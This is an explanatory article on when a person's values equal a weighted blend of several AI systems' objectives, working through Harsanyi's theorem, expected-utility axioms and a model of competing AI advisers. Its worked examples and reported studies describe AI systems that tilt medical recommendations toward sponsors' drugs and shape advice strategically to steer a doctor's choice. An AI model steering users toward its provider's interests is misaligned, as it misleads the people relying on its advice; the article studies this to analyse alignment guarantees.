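# When can a person's values be written as a weighted blend of several AI systems' objectives?

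## Objectives as numbers, and what a weighted blend of them is

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes its holder prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe people and firms. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use them to describe the objectives of AI systems. When a person takes advice from several AI systems, each system has its own utility function, which need not match the user's. A weighted sum of the systems' functions may still match it, meaning that multiplying each system's numbers by some weight and adding the results gives the user's numbers. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi answered a version of the question of which values allow this, for a society and its members.

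*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI systems about diagnosis and treatment. Each system favours better treatments, but it also favours the drugs of the company that built or sponsors it, so no single system shares the doctor's aim. But every drug has only one manufacturer, so these biases offset one another if all the relevant companies have a system on the market. The doctor's utility function is then the simple average of the systems' utility functions.

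Such commercial leanings are easy to produce. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an experiment at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai that gave 12 AI models 33 physician-written cases, with and without a clearly labelled drug advertisement before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and in 47.6% with it. Often all the treatments under consideration were clinically appropriate, which is when a doctor would have the most trouble noticing the tilt. Because the advertisement was in the prompt, the experiment provides little evidence about what the models had been trained to pursue.

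### Three treatments

Suppose the doctor can choose from three treatments. Treatment a comes from the company behind the first AI system, and treatment b comes from the company behind the second. Treatment c is an old generic drug that neither company has a stake in.

| Treatment | Doctor | First AI system | Second AI system | Half of each system, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 9 | 1 | 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 |
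| b | 5 | 1 | 9 | 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 |
| c | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 + 3.5 = 7 |

The first system ranks a first and the second ranks b first, so neither would have the doctor prescribe c. But averaging the two systems' utility functions gives exactly the doctor's figures of 5, 5 and 7 for a, b and c, which rank c first. The first system rates a four points above the doctor's figure and b four points below it, while the second does the reverse, so the two biases cancel in every row.

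A small change can break the cancellation. Suppose each system still overrates its own company's drug but rates the rival's drug as the doctor does. The first system's numbers are then 9, 5 and 7, and the second's are 5, 9 and 7. Their average is 7, 7 and 7, which no longer favors c as the doctor does. No other weights would restore that preference, because both systems put c exactly halfway between a and b, and so does every weighted sum of them. The doctor puts c two points above both. The closest any such sum can come to the doctor's numbers, even with a constant added, is 6 for all three treatments, which is one point off on each.

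In the example of Collina and colleagues, one-sided favouritism does no harm because every drug has a sponsor with a system on the market. Each drug gets one bonus, and equal bonuses don't change any choice. The favouritism does harm here because the generic has no sponsor and so gets no bonus. Different systems' biases can also favour the same product. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports on five models whose first choices, for a given active ingredient, went to a single product 97.5% of the time on average.

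### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

The table treats the result of each treatment as certain. In a clinic the result depends on things the doctor does not know, such as whether the patient is allergic. An outcome is one complete way things may turn out, for example an action together with the state of the world. Treatment a in a patient who is allergic to it is one outcome, and treatment a in a patient who tolerates it is another. A lottery is a list of outcomes with known probabilities that add up to 1. To value a lottery L, multiply the utility u of each outcome x by its probability p and add up the products. The total is the lottery's expected utility:

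EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If the doctor tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b, the first system values the lottery at ½ × 9 + ½ × 1 = 5. That is less than the 7 it assigns to c, even though it ranks a above c.

Lotteries also give the gaps between the numbers a meaning. If only the order mattered, the first system's 9, 7 and 1 for a, c and b could be replaced by 3, 2 and 1. But 7 lies three quarters of the way from 1 to 9, so the first system is indifferent between c for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of a and a one-quarter chance of b. It would prefer the lottery if the chance of a were 80%, and c if it were 70%. The same test can be run in reverse to measure a utility function that nobody has written down yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least.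 If the traveller would give up a sure trip to Bangkok for a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam only if the chance of Cardiff is at least three quarters, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

All this assumes that such numbers exist. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that they exist exactly when preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, the expected-utility axioms. A person "weakly prefers" one lottery to another if they find it at least as good.

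- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one of them to the other. Someone who cannot rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty, and does not find them equally good either, fails this condition.
- Transitivity: an agent who weakly prefers L to M and M to N also weakly prefers L to N. A person whose preferences ran in a circle could trade all the way round it, pay a little for the last swap, and end up holding the original option with less money.
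- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, some lottery over L and N is exactly as good as M. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, and yet would cross the street to pick up a $10 bill.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both L and M, with the same probability, does not change which of them the agent prefers. A doctor who prefers c to a should also prefer "c on heads, b on tails" to "a on heads, b on tails".

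Many people make choices that violate independence, even though it seems reasonable, and don't feel foolish doing so. The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. When people can choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, many take the certain sum. Replacing a 66% chance of $2,400 with a 66% chance of nothing in both options leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500. Many of the same people then switch to the larger prize. No utility function can produce both choices, because the replacement changes the expected utility of both options by the same amount.

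When the four axioms hold, one can build the utility function by first giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery over the best and worst outcomes. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, one can replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent lottery over the best and worst outcomes. Every lottery therefore reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery where that chance is higher.

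The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. Preferences determine a utility function except for its zero and its unit, so we can multiply all the numbers by any positive constant, and add any constant, without changing the preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The doctor's 5, 5 and 7 could as well be 0, 0 and 2, or 50, 50 and 70. The size of a weight is therefore hard to interpret, because it depends on the units of the function it multiplies.

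### Three kinds of sum

For two AI systems with utility functions U₁ and U₂, every sum at issue has the form

w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + k

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and k is a constant that moves the zero and affects no preference. What varies is the range of weights. In a linear sum they can be any numbers, including negative ones. A weighted blend allows only weights of zero or more. A convex combination is a weighted blend whose weights add up to 1, and the set of all convex combinations is the convex hull of the systems' utility functions.

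A graph shows the difference. Each utility function is a point whose horizontal coordinate is how far treatment a is rated above c, and whose vertical coordinate is how far b is rated above c. The first system rates a two points above c and b six points below c, so its point is (2, −6). The second system's point is (−6, 2) and the doctor's is (−2, −2). Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't move its point, because all three ratings change by the same amount. The origin represents indifference between the three treatments.

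The convex combinations form the straight segment between the two systems' points, and the doctor is at its midpoint. The weighted blends fill the wedge between the two rays that start at the centre and pass through the systems' points. The linear sums cover the whole sheet.

Any preferences over these three treatments can therefore be written as a linear sum of the two systems' objectives, so requiring only a linear sum excludes nothing. Take a patient who reacts badly to c and has utilities of 7, 7 and 5. The patient's point is (2, 2), on the opposite side of the centre from the doctor's. Weights of −½ and −½ with a constant of 12 reproduce these utilities exactly, but they mean that the patient does better when both systems do worse by their own objectives. Advice that served either system would tend to work against this patient. Requiring weights of zero or more rules out such cases.

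With more outcomes, even linear sums of two systems cannot match every person's values. A fourth treatment would add a third dimension to the sheet, and the linear sums of two systems would fill only a plane through that space. Linear sums can also fall short on the sheet itself, if both systems lie on one line through the centre. The two systems that overrate only their own company's drug do, at (2, −2) and (−2, 2), so all their linear sums lie on that line, and the doctor is not on it. Adding AI systems enlarges the region of convex combinations or leaves it unchanged. Two systems give a segment, three usually give a triangle, and more give a hull shaped like a rubber band stretched around pins at the systems' positions.

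The gap between the wedge and the segment matters less than it appears to in the drawing. Doubling the doctor's numbers to 10, 10 and 14 leaves the preferences unchanged but moves the point to (−4, −4), which is off the segment but still in the wedge, with weights of 1 and 1. Every ray inside the wedge crosses the segment, so anyone whose point is in the wedge can pick a unit that puts it on the segment, unless they are indifferent between all the options.

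Collina and colleagues' market alignment assumption places the user's utility close to a convex combination of the AI systems' utilities. They treat the rule that the weights add up to 1 as a convenience, noting that adding a system with a utility of 0 for everything lets the other weights add up to less than 1. On a graph, this adds a third point at the origin, which turns the segment between two systems into a triangle. When the units are already fixed, the rule does make the fit worse, though only slightly in their data. When they fitted 100 AI raters to people's average movie ratings, non-negative weights with no limit on their sum gave a mean squared error about 75% lower than the best single rater's, compared with about 71% lower for weights adding up to 1.

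### Whose objective, and in what sense

In this model, an AI system's objective is a utility function over the user's actions and the state of the world. A system's messages to the doctor affect its utility only through the doctor's actions. The first system's utility is 9 whenever the doctor prescribes a, even if the doctor never talked to it, and being popular or persuasive doesn't by itself increase that utility.

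The objective may belong to the company that trains the system. Collina and colleagues mostly write this way, describing companies that choose how their models will converse in order to influence what users do. They also allow a second reading, in which the objective is the AI system's own and differs from the user's because training is imprecise. The algebra is the same on both readings, but the reasons to expect a blend differ. Rival drug makers want opposite things because they compete, while errors in training cancel only if they scatter around the right answer.

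On either reading, the utility function is a modelling assumption. Assigning one to an AI system assumes that its choices between lotteries obey the four axioms, and nothing in the way developers build language models guarantees that. Assigning one to the company or the doctor makes the same assumption. The assumption does not require the AI system to have feelings or to store its utility as a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the view that utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, from the view that it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. The second view is enough for everything above, but it still requires a consistent pattern of preferences to represent.

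Experimenters usually have to use a looser measure of utility. In one test, Collina and colleagues had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios from 0 to 100 under many different prompts. They rescaled each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as the utility function of a separate AI system. A score of 75 is a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense only if the system would be willing to trade that scenario for a 75% chance of one it scores at 100 and a 25% chance of one it scores at 0. The experiment didn't test this, because it collected ratings without offering any such trades.

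## Harsanyi's theorem as a test for whether a blend exists

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a society and an observer who judges what is good for it. The observer can be any individual who takes up a moral point of view, as d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. Harsanyi assumed that the observer and every member of the society have preferences over lotteries that meet the expected-utility axioms. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. It follows that the observer's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant.

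These assumptions mention neither addition nor weights, so it is surprising that they lead to a sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the sum comes from with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a fair coin decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of the two gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both, so neither minds which lottery they face. The observer must therefore be indifferent too. If the observer gives the outcome with two coconuts a value of 0, this means that

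½ × value(apple, strawberry) = ½ × value(apple, coconut) + ½ × value(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides shows that the value of pleasing both people equals the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone.

Harsanyi defended his condition on moral grounds. He argued that if no member cares which of two options comes about and the observer still prefers one, the observer must be serving something other than the members, such as "the separate interests of a superindividual state". Economists such as Amartya Sen and John Weymark later doubted that the resulting sum amounts to utilitarianism, but their doubts concern how to interpret the sum and don't affect the mathematics.

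### AI systems in the place of the members

The theorem can be applied to AI advice by replacing the members with the AI systems and the observer with the person who consults them. The algebra stays the same, but the moral argument no longer applies. The doctor has no duty to give weight to the first system's preference for treatment a, or to go along when both systems prefer the same option. Whether the doctor's preferences fit with what the systems agree on is a question of fact, and they may not.

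Alignment researchers also use the theorem in its original direction. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites it to justify aligning a single language model with the average of many users' utility functions. The members in that case are people, so Harsanyi's moral argument still has some force.

The version of the theorem that suits AI advice replaces indifference with weak preference. The unanimity condition holds if, whenever every AI system weakly prefers one lottery to another, so does the person. When there are finitely many outcomes, the theorem then says:

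*The person's utility function is a weighted blend of the AI systems' utility functions exactly when the unanimity condition holds.*

We can settle whether a blend exists by looking for weights or by looking for a pair of lotteries on which the person opposes all the systems at once. A single such pair rules out every set of weights, and if there is no such pair, suitable weights exist even if nobody has calculated them. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, describes how differing beliefs undermine the theorem.

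### Why the two conditions are equivalent

One direction takes a line of algebra. Call the person's utility function V, and suppose that it is a weighted blend, V = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ + k. When lottery L replaces lottery M, the person's expected utility changes by

w₁ × (first system's gain) + … + wₙ × (last system's gain)

The constant k drops out because it is the same for both lotteries. If every system weakly prefers L, all the gains are zero or more. The weights are also zero or more, so the person's gain must be zero or more.

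For the other direction, suppose that no blend matches V. We need to find two lotteries on which the person opposes all the systems. With three treatments we can return to the graph of how far each utility function rates a and b above c. Replacing one lottery with another changes the chances of a and b, and the chance of c changes by whatever keeps the total at 1. The gain from the swap is

(change in chance of a) × (rating of a above c) + (change in chance of b) × (rating of b above c)

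For example, replacing a coin toss between a and b with c for certain lowers the chances of a and b by ½ each. The first system's point is (2, −6), so its gain is −½ × 2 + (−½) × (−6) = 2. This equals the 7 it assigns to c minus the 5 it assigns to the toss.

For any swap, the points with zero gain form a straight line through the origin. The gain is positive for utility functions on one side of the line and negative for those on the other. Every line through the origin also comes from some swap.

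The weighted blends fill a wedge with its tip at the origin. If the person's point is outside the wedge, we can draw a line through the origin with that point strictly on one side and the whole wedge on the other, perhaps touching the line. The swap corresponding to this line makes the person worse off but no AI system worse off. To get actual lotteries, we start from one that gives all three treatments some chance, and shrink the swap's changes to those chances until none falls below zero. Shrinking makes the gains and losses smaller without changing who gains and who loses.

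The same argument works with m outcomes, where a utility function is a point in m − 1 dimensions and the wedge becomes a cone. If the person's point lies outside the cone, a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line on a sheet, separates the two. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that this hyperplane exists because the cone is built from finitely many points. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) uses this argument, including the shrinking step, for two groups that merge into one.

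In *A note on affine aggregation*, De Meyer and Mongin (1995) instead give the observer and each individual an axis, so each swap becomes a point that records everyone's gain or loss. The unanimity condition keeps these points out of the region where the observer loses and nobody else does, and a hyperplane separating the points from that region supplies the weights. The number of axes doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, so the proof also works for infinitely many outcomes, which Weymark's proofs did not cover. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) points out that Harsanyi's own proof used unstated assumptions that the theorem does not need.

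### A conflict that appears only with lotteries

The patient who reacts badly to treatment c has utilities of 7, 7 and 5 for a, b and c. Halving them and adding 1.5 gives 5, 5 and 4, which represent the same preferences in a larger unit. The patient consults the two original AI systems. The first has utilities of 9, 1 and 7, and the second has 1, 9 and 7.

An obvious check is to compare the treatments in pairs and see whether the systems ever agree on a preference that the patient opposes. The first system ranks the treatments a, c, b from best to worst, and the second ranks them in the reverse order. The check therefore finds no problem, because the systems disagree on every pair.

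The conflict appears once a coin toss is among the options. Both systems value a toss between a and b at 5 and treatment c at 7, so both prefer c. The patient values the toss at 5 and c at 4, so the patient prefers the toss. This one disagreement proves that no weighted blend of the two systems' objectives matches the patient's values. The coin can also be biased. As long as the chance of a is between one quarter and three quarters, both systems find c at least as good as the toss, and the patient finds it worse.

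Solving for the weights gives the same answer. A sum that matches the patient's utilities has to satisfy

9w₁ + w₂ + k = 5
w₁ + 9w₂ + k = 5
7w₁ + 7w₂ + k = 4

The first two equations make the weights equal. The third then gives w₁ = w₂ = −¼, with k = 7.5. This is the only solution, and both weights are negative.

Rankings of the treatments could not have revealed this. Suppose both systems rated c at 3 instead of 7. The first would still rank the treatments a, c, b and the second b, c, a, and the patient's numbers would not change. But weights of ¼ each and a constant of 2.5 would now reproduce the patient's 5, 5 and 4 exactly. Both systems would value the coin toss at 5 and c at only 3, so they would prefer the toss, as the patient does. Whether a blend exists depends on how highly each system rates c relative to a and b, and only choices between lotteries reveal that.

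### The sign of the weights

Different versions of the unanimity condition restrict the weights differently. The table follows De Meyer and Mongin, with AI systems in place of individuals.

| Condition on the person | Weights that must exist |
|---|---|
| Is indifferent whenever every system is | Any numbers, including negative ones |
| Weakly prefers whatever every system weakly prefers | Zero or more |
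| Meets the first condition, and strictly prefers an option if every system weakly prefers it and at least one strictly does | All above zero |

The first row is Harsanyi's original condition. It allows negative weights because it only covers cases where no system has a preference. As Kurata and Nakamura (2026) explain in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, the condition lets the observer respond to the individuals' preferences in the opposite direction. With the two original systems and three treatments, no two different lotteries leave both systems indifferent, so everyone satisfies the condition, including the patient.

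The condition in the third row rules out ignoring a system altogether. If a person has the same utilities as the first system, their values are a blend with weights of 1 and 0. The first system is indifferent between c and a lottery that gives a three-quarters chance of a and a one-quarter chance of b, because it values both options at 7. The second system prefers c, which it values at 7, to the lottery, which it values at 3. The person is indifferent, like the first system, so they meet the second condition but not the third.

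Checking only cases where every system strictly prefers the same option can fail to detect that no blend exists. For example, the two systems described earlier, which overrate only their own company's drug, assign a, b and c utilities of 9, 5 and 7 and of 5, 9 and 7, respectively. Whatever one gains from a swap, the other loses, so they never both strictly prefer the same lottery. Every possible person would therefore pass the check, even the doctor, whose utilities no linear sum of these two can match. The indifference condition catches the problem because both systems are indifferent between c and a coin toss between a and b, while the doctor is not.

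De Meyer and Mongin give a similar example. They show that the problem disappears if there is at least one pair of lotteries that all the individuals strictly rank the same way. No such pair exists if one of the systems assigns a utility of 0 to everything, because that system never strictly prefers one lottery to another. Collina and colleagues allow a market to include such a system, and a market that does therefore needs the weak version of the test.

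### When the weights are unique

The lottery with a three-quarters chance of a can also be used to find the second system's weight. Replacing it with c gains the first system nothing and the second system 4, so any gain or loss for the person must come from the second system's weight. Dividing the person's gain by 4 gives that weight. The doctor values the lottery at 5 and c at 7, so the weight is 2 ÷ 4 = ½. The patient values the lottery at 5 and c at 4, so the weight is −¼. A lottery with a one-quarter chance of a and a three-quarters chance of b gives the first system's weight in the same way.

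So for these two systems, we can ask the person two questions instead of checking infinitely many pairs of lotteries. If the person finds c at least as good as both lotteries, a weighted blend exists. If the person prefers either lottery to c, that answer shows which weight is negative.

This works because, for each system, there are two lotteries that every other system values equally but that system does not. D'Aspremont and Mongin call this condition Independent Prospects, and it makes the weights unique. Nakamura credits Weymark with showing that it is equivalent to affine independence, a form of linear independence in which no system's utility function equals a linear combination of the others' plus a constant. The condition requires more outcomes than systems, so with three treatments at most two systems can satisfy it.

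Suppose we add a third system that shares the doctor's utilities of 5, 5 and 7. The doctor's utility function can then be written with weights of 0, 0 and 1 on the three systems, with weights of ½, ½ and 0, or with weights of −½, −½ and 2. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, warns that when the utility functions are dependent, a strong unanimity condition guarantees that positive weights exist, but other weights may also fit. A negative weight therefore proves that no blend exists only if the weights are unique. The patient's weights of −¼ are unique because the two original systems are affinely independent, so they do prove that no blend exists.

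### When the fit is only approximate

A person may oppose a unanimous preference of the AI systems only when little is at stake. The exact theorem treats this as a failure like any other. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, measures how serious the failure is. Look at every pair of lotteries where all the systems weakly prefer L to M, and find the pair where the person would lose the most by accepting L in place of M. If the weights can be any size from zero up, then

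smallest possible ε = ½ × the person's largest loss

For the patient, the largest loss is 1, from accepting c in place of the coin toss, so ε is ½. For the doctor facing the two systems that overrate only their own drug, the largest loss is 2. Both systems are indifferent between c and the toss, so they weakly prefer the toss, but switching from c to the toss would take the doctor from 7 to 5. This makes ε 1, which is also the gap that the best constant fit leaves on each treatment.

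ε cannot be smaller than half the loss. If some blend is within ε of the person's utility on every outcome, its expected utility is also within ε of the person's for every lottery. When all the systems weakly prefer L to M, the blend's expected utility is at least as high for L as for M. The person's expected utility may be up to ε above the blend's at M and up to ε below it at L, so the person loses at most 2ε when L replaces M. Collina and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same 2ε allowance for users of competing AI systems.

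Linear programming shows that ε need not be larger either. A linear program minimizes or maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Mandler (2005), in *Harsanyi's utilitarianism via linear programming*, used one for a short proof of the exact theorem. In the approximate case, the program chooses the weights, the constant and ε to make ε as small as possible. Writing B for the blend, there are two constraints for each outcome x:

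V(x) − B(x) ≤ ε and B(x) − V(x) ≤ ε

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, whose best value is the same whenever both programs have a solution. The dual attaches a multiplier of zero or more to each constraint. Call the multipliers q(x) for the first kind of constraint and p(x) for the second. Each quantity that the original program can choose puts a restriction on them:

- Because ε appears in every constraint, all the multipliers together add up to 1.
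- Because the constant can move freely up or down, the q's and the p's have equal totals, so each set adds up to ½. Doubling them turns the q's into a lottery M and the p's into a lottery L.
- Because the weights cannot be negative, every AI system must weakly prefer L to M.

The dual maximizes the sum of q(x)V(x) minus the sum of p(x)V(x). This difference is half of what the person loses when L replaces M. The dual's maximum is therefore half the person's largest loss, which is also the smallest ε. Nascimento derives the formula from the minimax theorem instead, so the result also covers many cases with infinitely many outcomes, though the number of individuals must still be finite.

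### Reading the size of the error

An ε of ½ is as bad as possible for this patient. If all the weights are zero, the blend is a constant. Setting that constant halfway between the utilities of the person's best and worst outcomes gives an error of half the person's utility range, whatever the AI systems' objectives are. The patient's utilities run from 4 to 5, so the constant 4.5 achieves an ε of ½. Giving either system any positive weight makes the fit worse.

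Another person, who rates treatments a, b and c at 8, 4 and 5, also fails the unanimity condition. The first system is indifferent between c and the lottery with a three-quarters chance of a, and the second prefers c, but this person values the lottery at 7 and c at 5. Following a unanimous preference never lowers this person's rating by more than these two points, so ε is 1. A weight of ½ on the first system, zero on the second and a constant of 2.5 gives 7, 3 and 6, which is one point off on each treatment. The best constant on its own would be two points off on a and b.

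| Utilities for a, b, c | Largest loss | Smallest ε | ε with all weights zero | Smallest ε as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 7 (doctor) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 8, 4, 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5, 5, 4 (patient) | 1 | ½ | ½ | 100% |

The AI systems' objectives give some information about the values of the person in the middle row but no useful information about the patient's, even though the patient has a smaller ε. The last column shows this difference and, unlike ε, doesn't depend on the person's unit of utility. With the patient's original numbers of 7, 7 and 5, ε would be 1, although the preferences are the same. Nascimento notes that changing the units of the individuals' utilities doesn't change ε, because the weights adjust to compensate.

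Another kind of near miss occurs when the person shares the AI systems' preference for an option only if each system prefers it by a clear margin. Nascimento shows that, for finitely many outcomes, a blend still exists with a limited error. The error is at most half the sum of the systems' margins, with each margin multiplied by that system's weight. This limit is harder to use because it depends on the weights as well as the margins.

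The formula for ε also changes if the weights have to add up to 1, as they do in the market alignment assumption. For example, an exact fit to the doctor's doubled utilities of 10, 10 and 14 needs weights of 1 and 1. With weights that add up to 1, the best fit is one point off on each treatment, even with a constant added. A person can therefore pass the unanimity test perfectly and still have a positive ε under market alignment.

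## Why a blend would help a user of competing AI systems

If a user's utility function is a weighted blend of several AI systems' utility functions, competition between the systems can get the user good advice, even if each system would mislead the user if it had no rivals. Collina and colleagues proved this for a simple model of the market for AI advice, in a paper posted in September 2025 and revised in February 2026.

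### The market as a game

The model has one user and several providers, the companies that build the AI systems. Events happen in this order:

1. Each provider commits to a policy for its AI system. The policy fixes how the system responds at every point in a conversation.
2. The user learns what the policies are, and decides how to converse and how to act on the answers.
3. Chance determines the facts of the case. The AI systems observe some of them, and the user may observe others.
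4. The user converses with the systems and then acts.
5. The action and the facts together make up the outcome, which determines everyone's utility.

The first step reflects how companies release language models, since training is expensive and a released model's weights stay fixed while people use it. The second step assumes that users learn from experience and reputation how each product behaves. The theoretical model builds on Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics that studies how an informed sender chooses what to reveal to a receiver. The receiver knows the sender's policy and draws the correct conclusions from each message.

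The providers are in equilibrium when none of them could raise its own expected utility by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. Collina and colleagues compare the user's utility in equilibrium with what the user would get from a perfectly aligned system, one with the user's own utility function. The aligned policy is the policy that such a system would choose.

Their main assumption is market alignment. It holds if there are weights w₁, …, wₙ of zero or more that add up to 1, a constant k (the offset) and an alignment error ε such that, for every outcome x,

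|w₁U₁(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x) + k − V(x)| ≤ ε

where U₁, …, Uₙ are the AI systems' utility functions and V is the user's.

### Choosing a single adviser

In the simplest version of the model, the best-AI selection game, the user tries all the systems and then consults only the one whose advice gives the highest expected utility. An employer that signs a contract with one provider after a trial period does much the same. The other providers still care about what the user does.

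Suppose the three treatments come in unmarked boxes, in a random order that both AI systems know and the doctor doesn't. The doctor values a, b and c at 5, 5 and 7, so picking a box without advice is worth 17/3 on average, or about 5.67.

Suppose only the first system is on the market. It values a, b and c at 9, 1 and 7, so it does best when the doctor picks a. If it always recommended the box with a, the doctor, who knows its policy, would pick one of the other boxes, which are worth 6 to the doctor on average, compared with 5 for a. But it can recommend the box with a two thirds of the time and the box with c one third of the time. The recommended box is then worth ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 7 = 5.67 to the doctor. The other boxes are worth the same on average, so the doctor has no reason to ignore the advice. The system's expected utility is 8.33, and the doctor does no better than by picking a box at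 random.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies another market with a single adviser. The user has to guess a series of yes-or-no facts, and the AI system knows the facts but does best when the user guesses "yes" as often as possible. When the system uses a policy optimal for itself, its advice removes at most half of the errors the user would have made without it. If the facts are independent, the advice removes none.

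Now suppose the second system, which values a, b and c at 1, 9 and 7, also competes to advise the doctor. While the doctor follows the first system's advice, the second system's expected utility is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 7 = 3. It can do better by recommending b slightly less than two thirds of the time and c otherwise. The doctor would switch to it because this policy leads to c slightly more often, and the second system's expected utility would rise to about 8.3. The first system could then win the doctor back by recommending c a little more often than that.

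This undercutting can stop only when the doctor's chosen system always recommends c. The doctor then gets 7, and so do both systems. If both always recommend c, neither can gain by favouring its own drug again, because the doctor would use the other system.

### Why the user loses at most 2ε

The general proof doesn't need to follow the undercutting step by step. Let D be the lottery over outcomes that the user faces in equilibrium, and D* the lottery that the aligned policy would produce. Suppose that D is worse for the user than D* by more than 2ε. The proof shows that this is impossible:

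1. Any provider could switch to the aligned policy. The user would then choose that provider, because no other policy on the market is as good. The result would be D*, whichever provider had switched.
2. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching. So every system's expected utility is at least as high under D as under D*.
3. Multiply each of these inequalities by the system's weight and add them up. The weights are zero or more, so no inequality changes direction. The weighted sum of the systems' expected utilities is therefore at least as high under D as under D*.
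4. This weighted sum equals the expected utility of the blend, apart from the constant. So the blend's expected utility is at least as high under D as under D*.
5. The blend is within ε of the user's utility on every outcome, so it is also within ε on average. The user's expected utility under D is therefore at most 2ε lower than under D*, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Step 4 uses linearity, which means that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Most other ways of combining utilities lack this property. Consider a user whose utility is always the lower of the two systems' utilities. Suppose one system's utility is 1 for a and 9 for b, and the other's is 9 for a and 1 for b. Both systems value a fair coin toss between a and b at 5, but the toss is worth only 1 to the user, because the lower utility is 1 whichever way the coin lands. The systems' expected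 utilities therefore don't determine the user's, and the proof would fail at this step.

The proof is closely related to Harsanyi's theorem. Step 2 shows that all the systems weakly prefer D to D*, and steps 3 to 5 repeat the earlier argument that following such a preference leaves the user worse off by at most 2ε. Competition matters because, without it, a policy can remain in place even though some of the providers would be better off under the aligned policy.

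Providers usually want customers as well as influence. Paying each provider a fixed fee when the user chooses its system would not weaken the guarantee, because the fee gives the other providers an extra reason to switch to the aligned policy and makes no difference to the provider that already has the user.

The guarantee can still be too weak to be useful. The two systems that overrate only their own company's drug have utilities for a, b and c of 9, 5 and 7, and of 5, 9 and 7. Their best blend has an ε of 1, so the theorem guarantees the doctor only 7 − 2 = 5, less than a blind pick is worth. Yet undercutting works in this market too. If the doctor sometimes ends up with a or b, at least one system has an expected utility of 7 or less. That system could get more than 7 by offering to recommend its own drug slightly less often than the doctor now ends up with a or b. The only equilibrium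 outcome is therefore that the doctor gets c.

If both systems instead have utilities of 9, 1 and 7, ε is again 1, provided the weights can add up to any total, which the theorem allows. Both systems can now recommend *a* two thirds of the time, and neither has any reason to undercut the other, so the doctor is no better off than with a blind pick. ε is the same in both markets, although competition helps the doctor in one and may not in the other.

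### A judge with two advisers

Even an exact blend doesn't help if the providers ignore each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The prosecutor benefits only from convictions, and more if the defendant is guilty. The defence lawyer benefits only from acquittals, and more if the defendant is innocent. Their utilities add up exactly to the judge's:

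| Outcome | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict a guilty defendant | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Convict an innocent defendant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquit a guilty defendant | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Acquit an innocent defendant | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both advisers know whether the defendant is guilty. The judge knows only that the chance of guilt is two thirds, and acquits when guilt and innocence are equally likely.

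Suppose each adviser chooses a policy as if the judge heard from nobody else. Guilt is more likely than not, so a judge with no further information would convict, and the prosecutor therefore reveals nothing. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. When the judge hears "innocent", the chance of guilt is exactly one half, so the judge acquits.

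The judge's expected utility is then 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. The judge would also get 5/3 by convicting everyone without any advice, so the advice doesn't help.

This is not an equilibrium. The prosecutor's expected utility is 2/3, because the judge convicts only half of the guilty defendants. If the prosecutor revealed the truth in every case, the judge would convict all of them, and the prosecutor's expected utility would rise to 4/3. The defence lawyer's expected utility would fall from 1 to 2/3. The prosecutor would gain 2/3 and the defence lawyer would lose 1/3, so the judge would gain the difference, 1/3.

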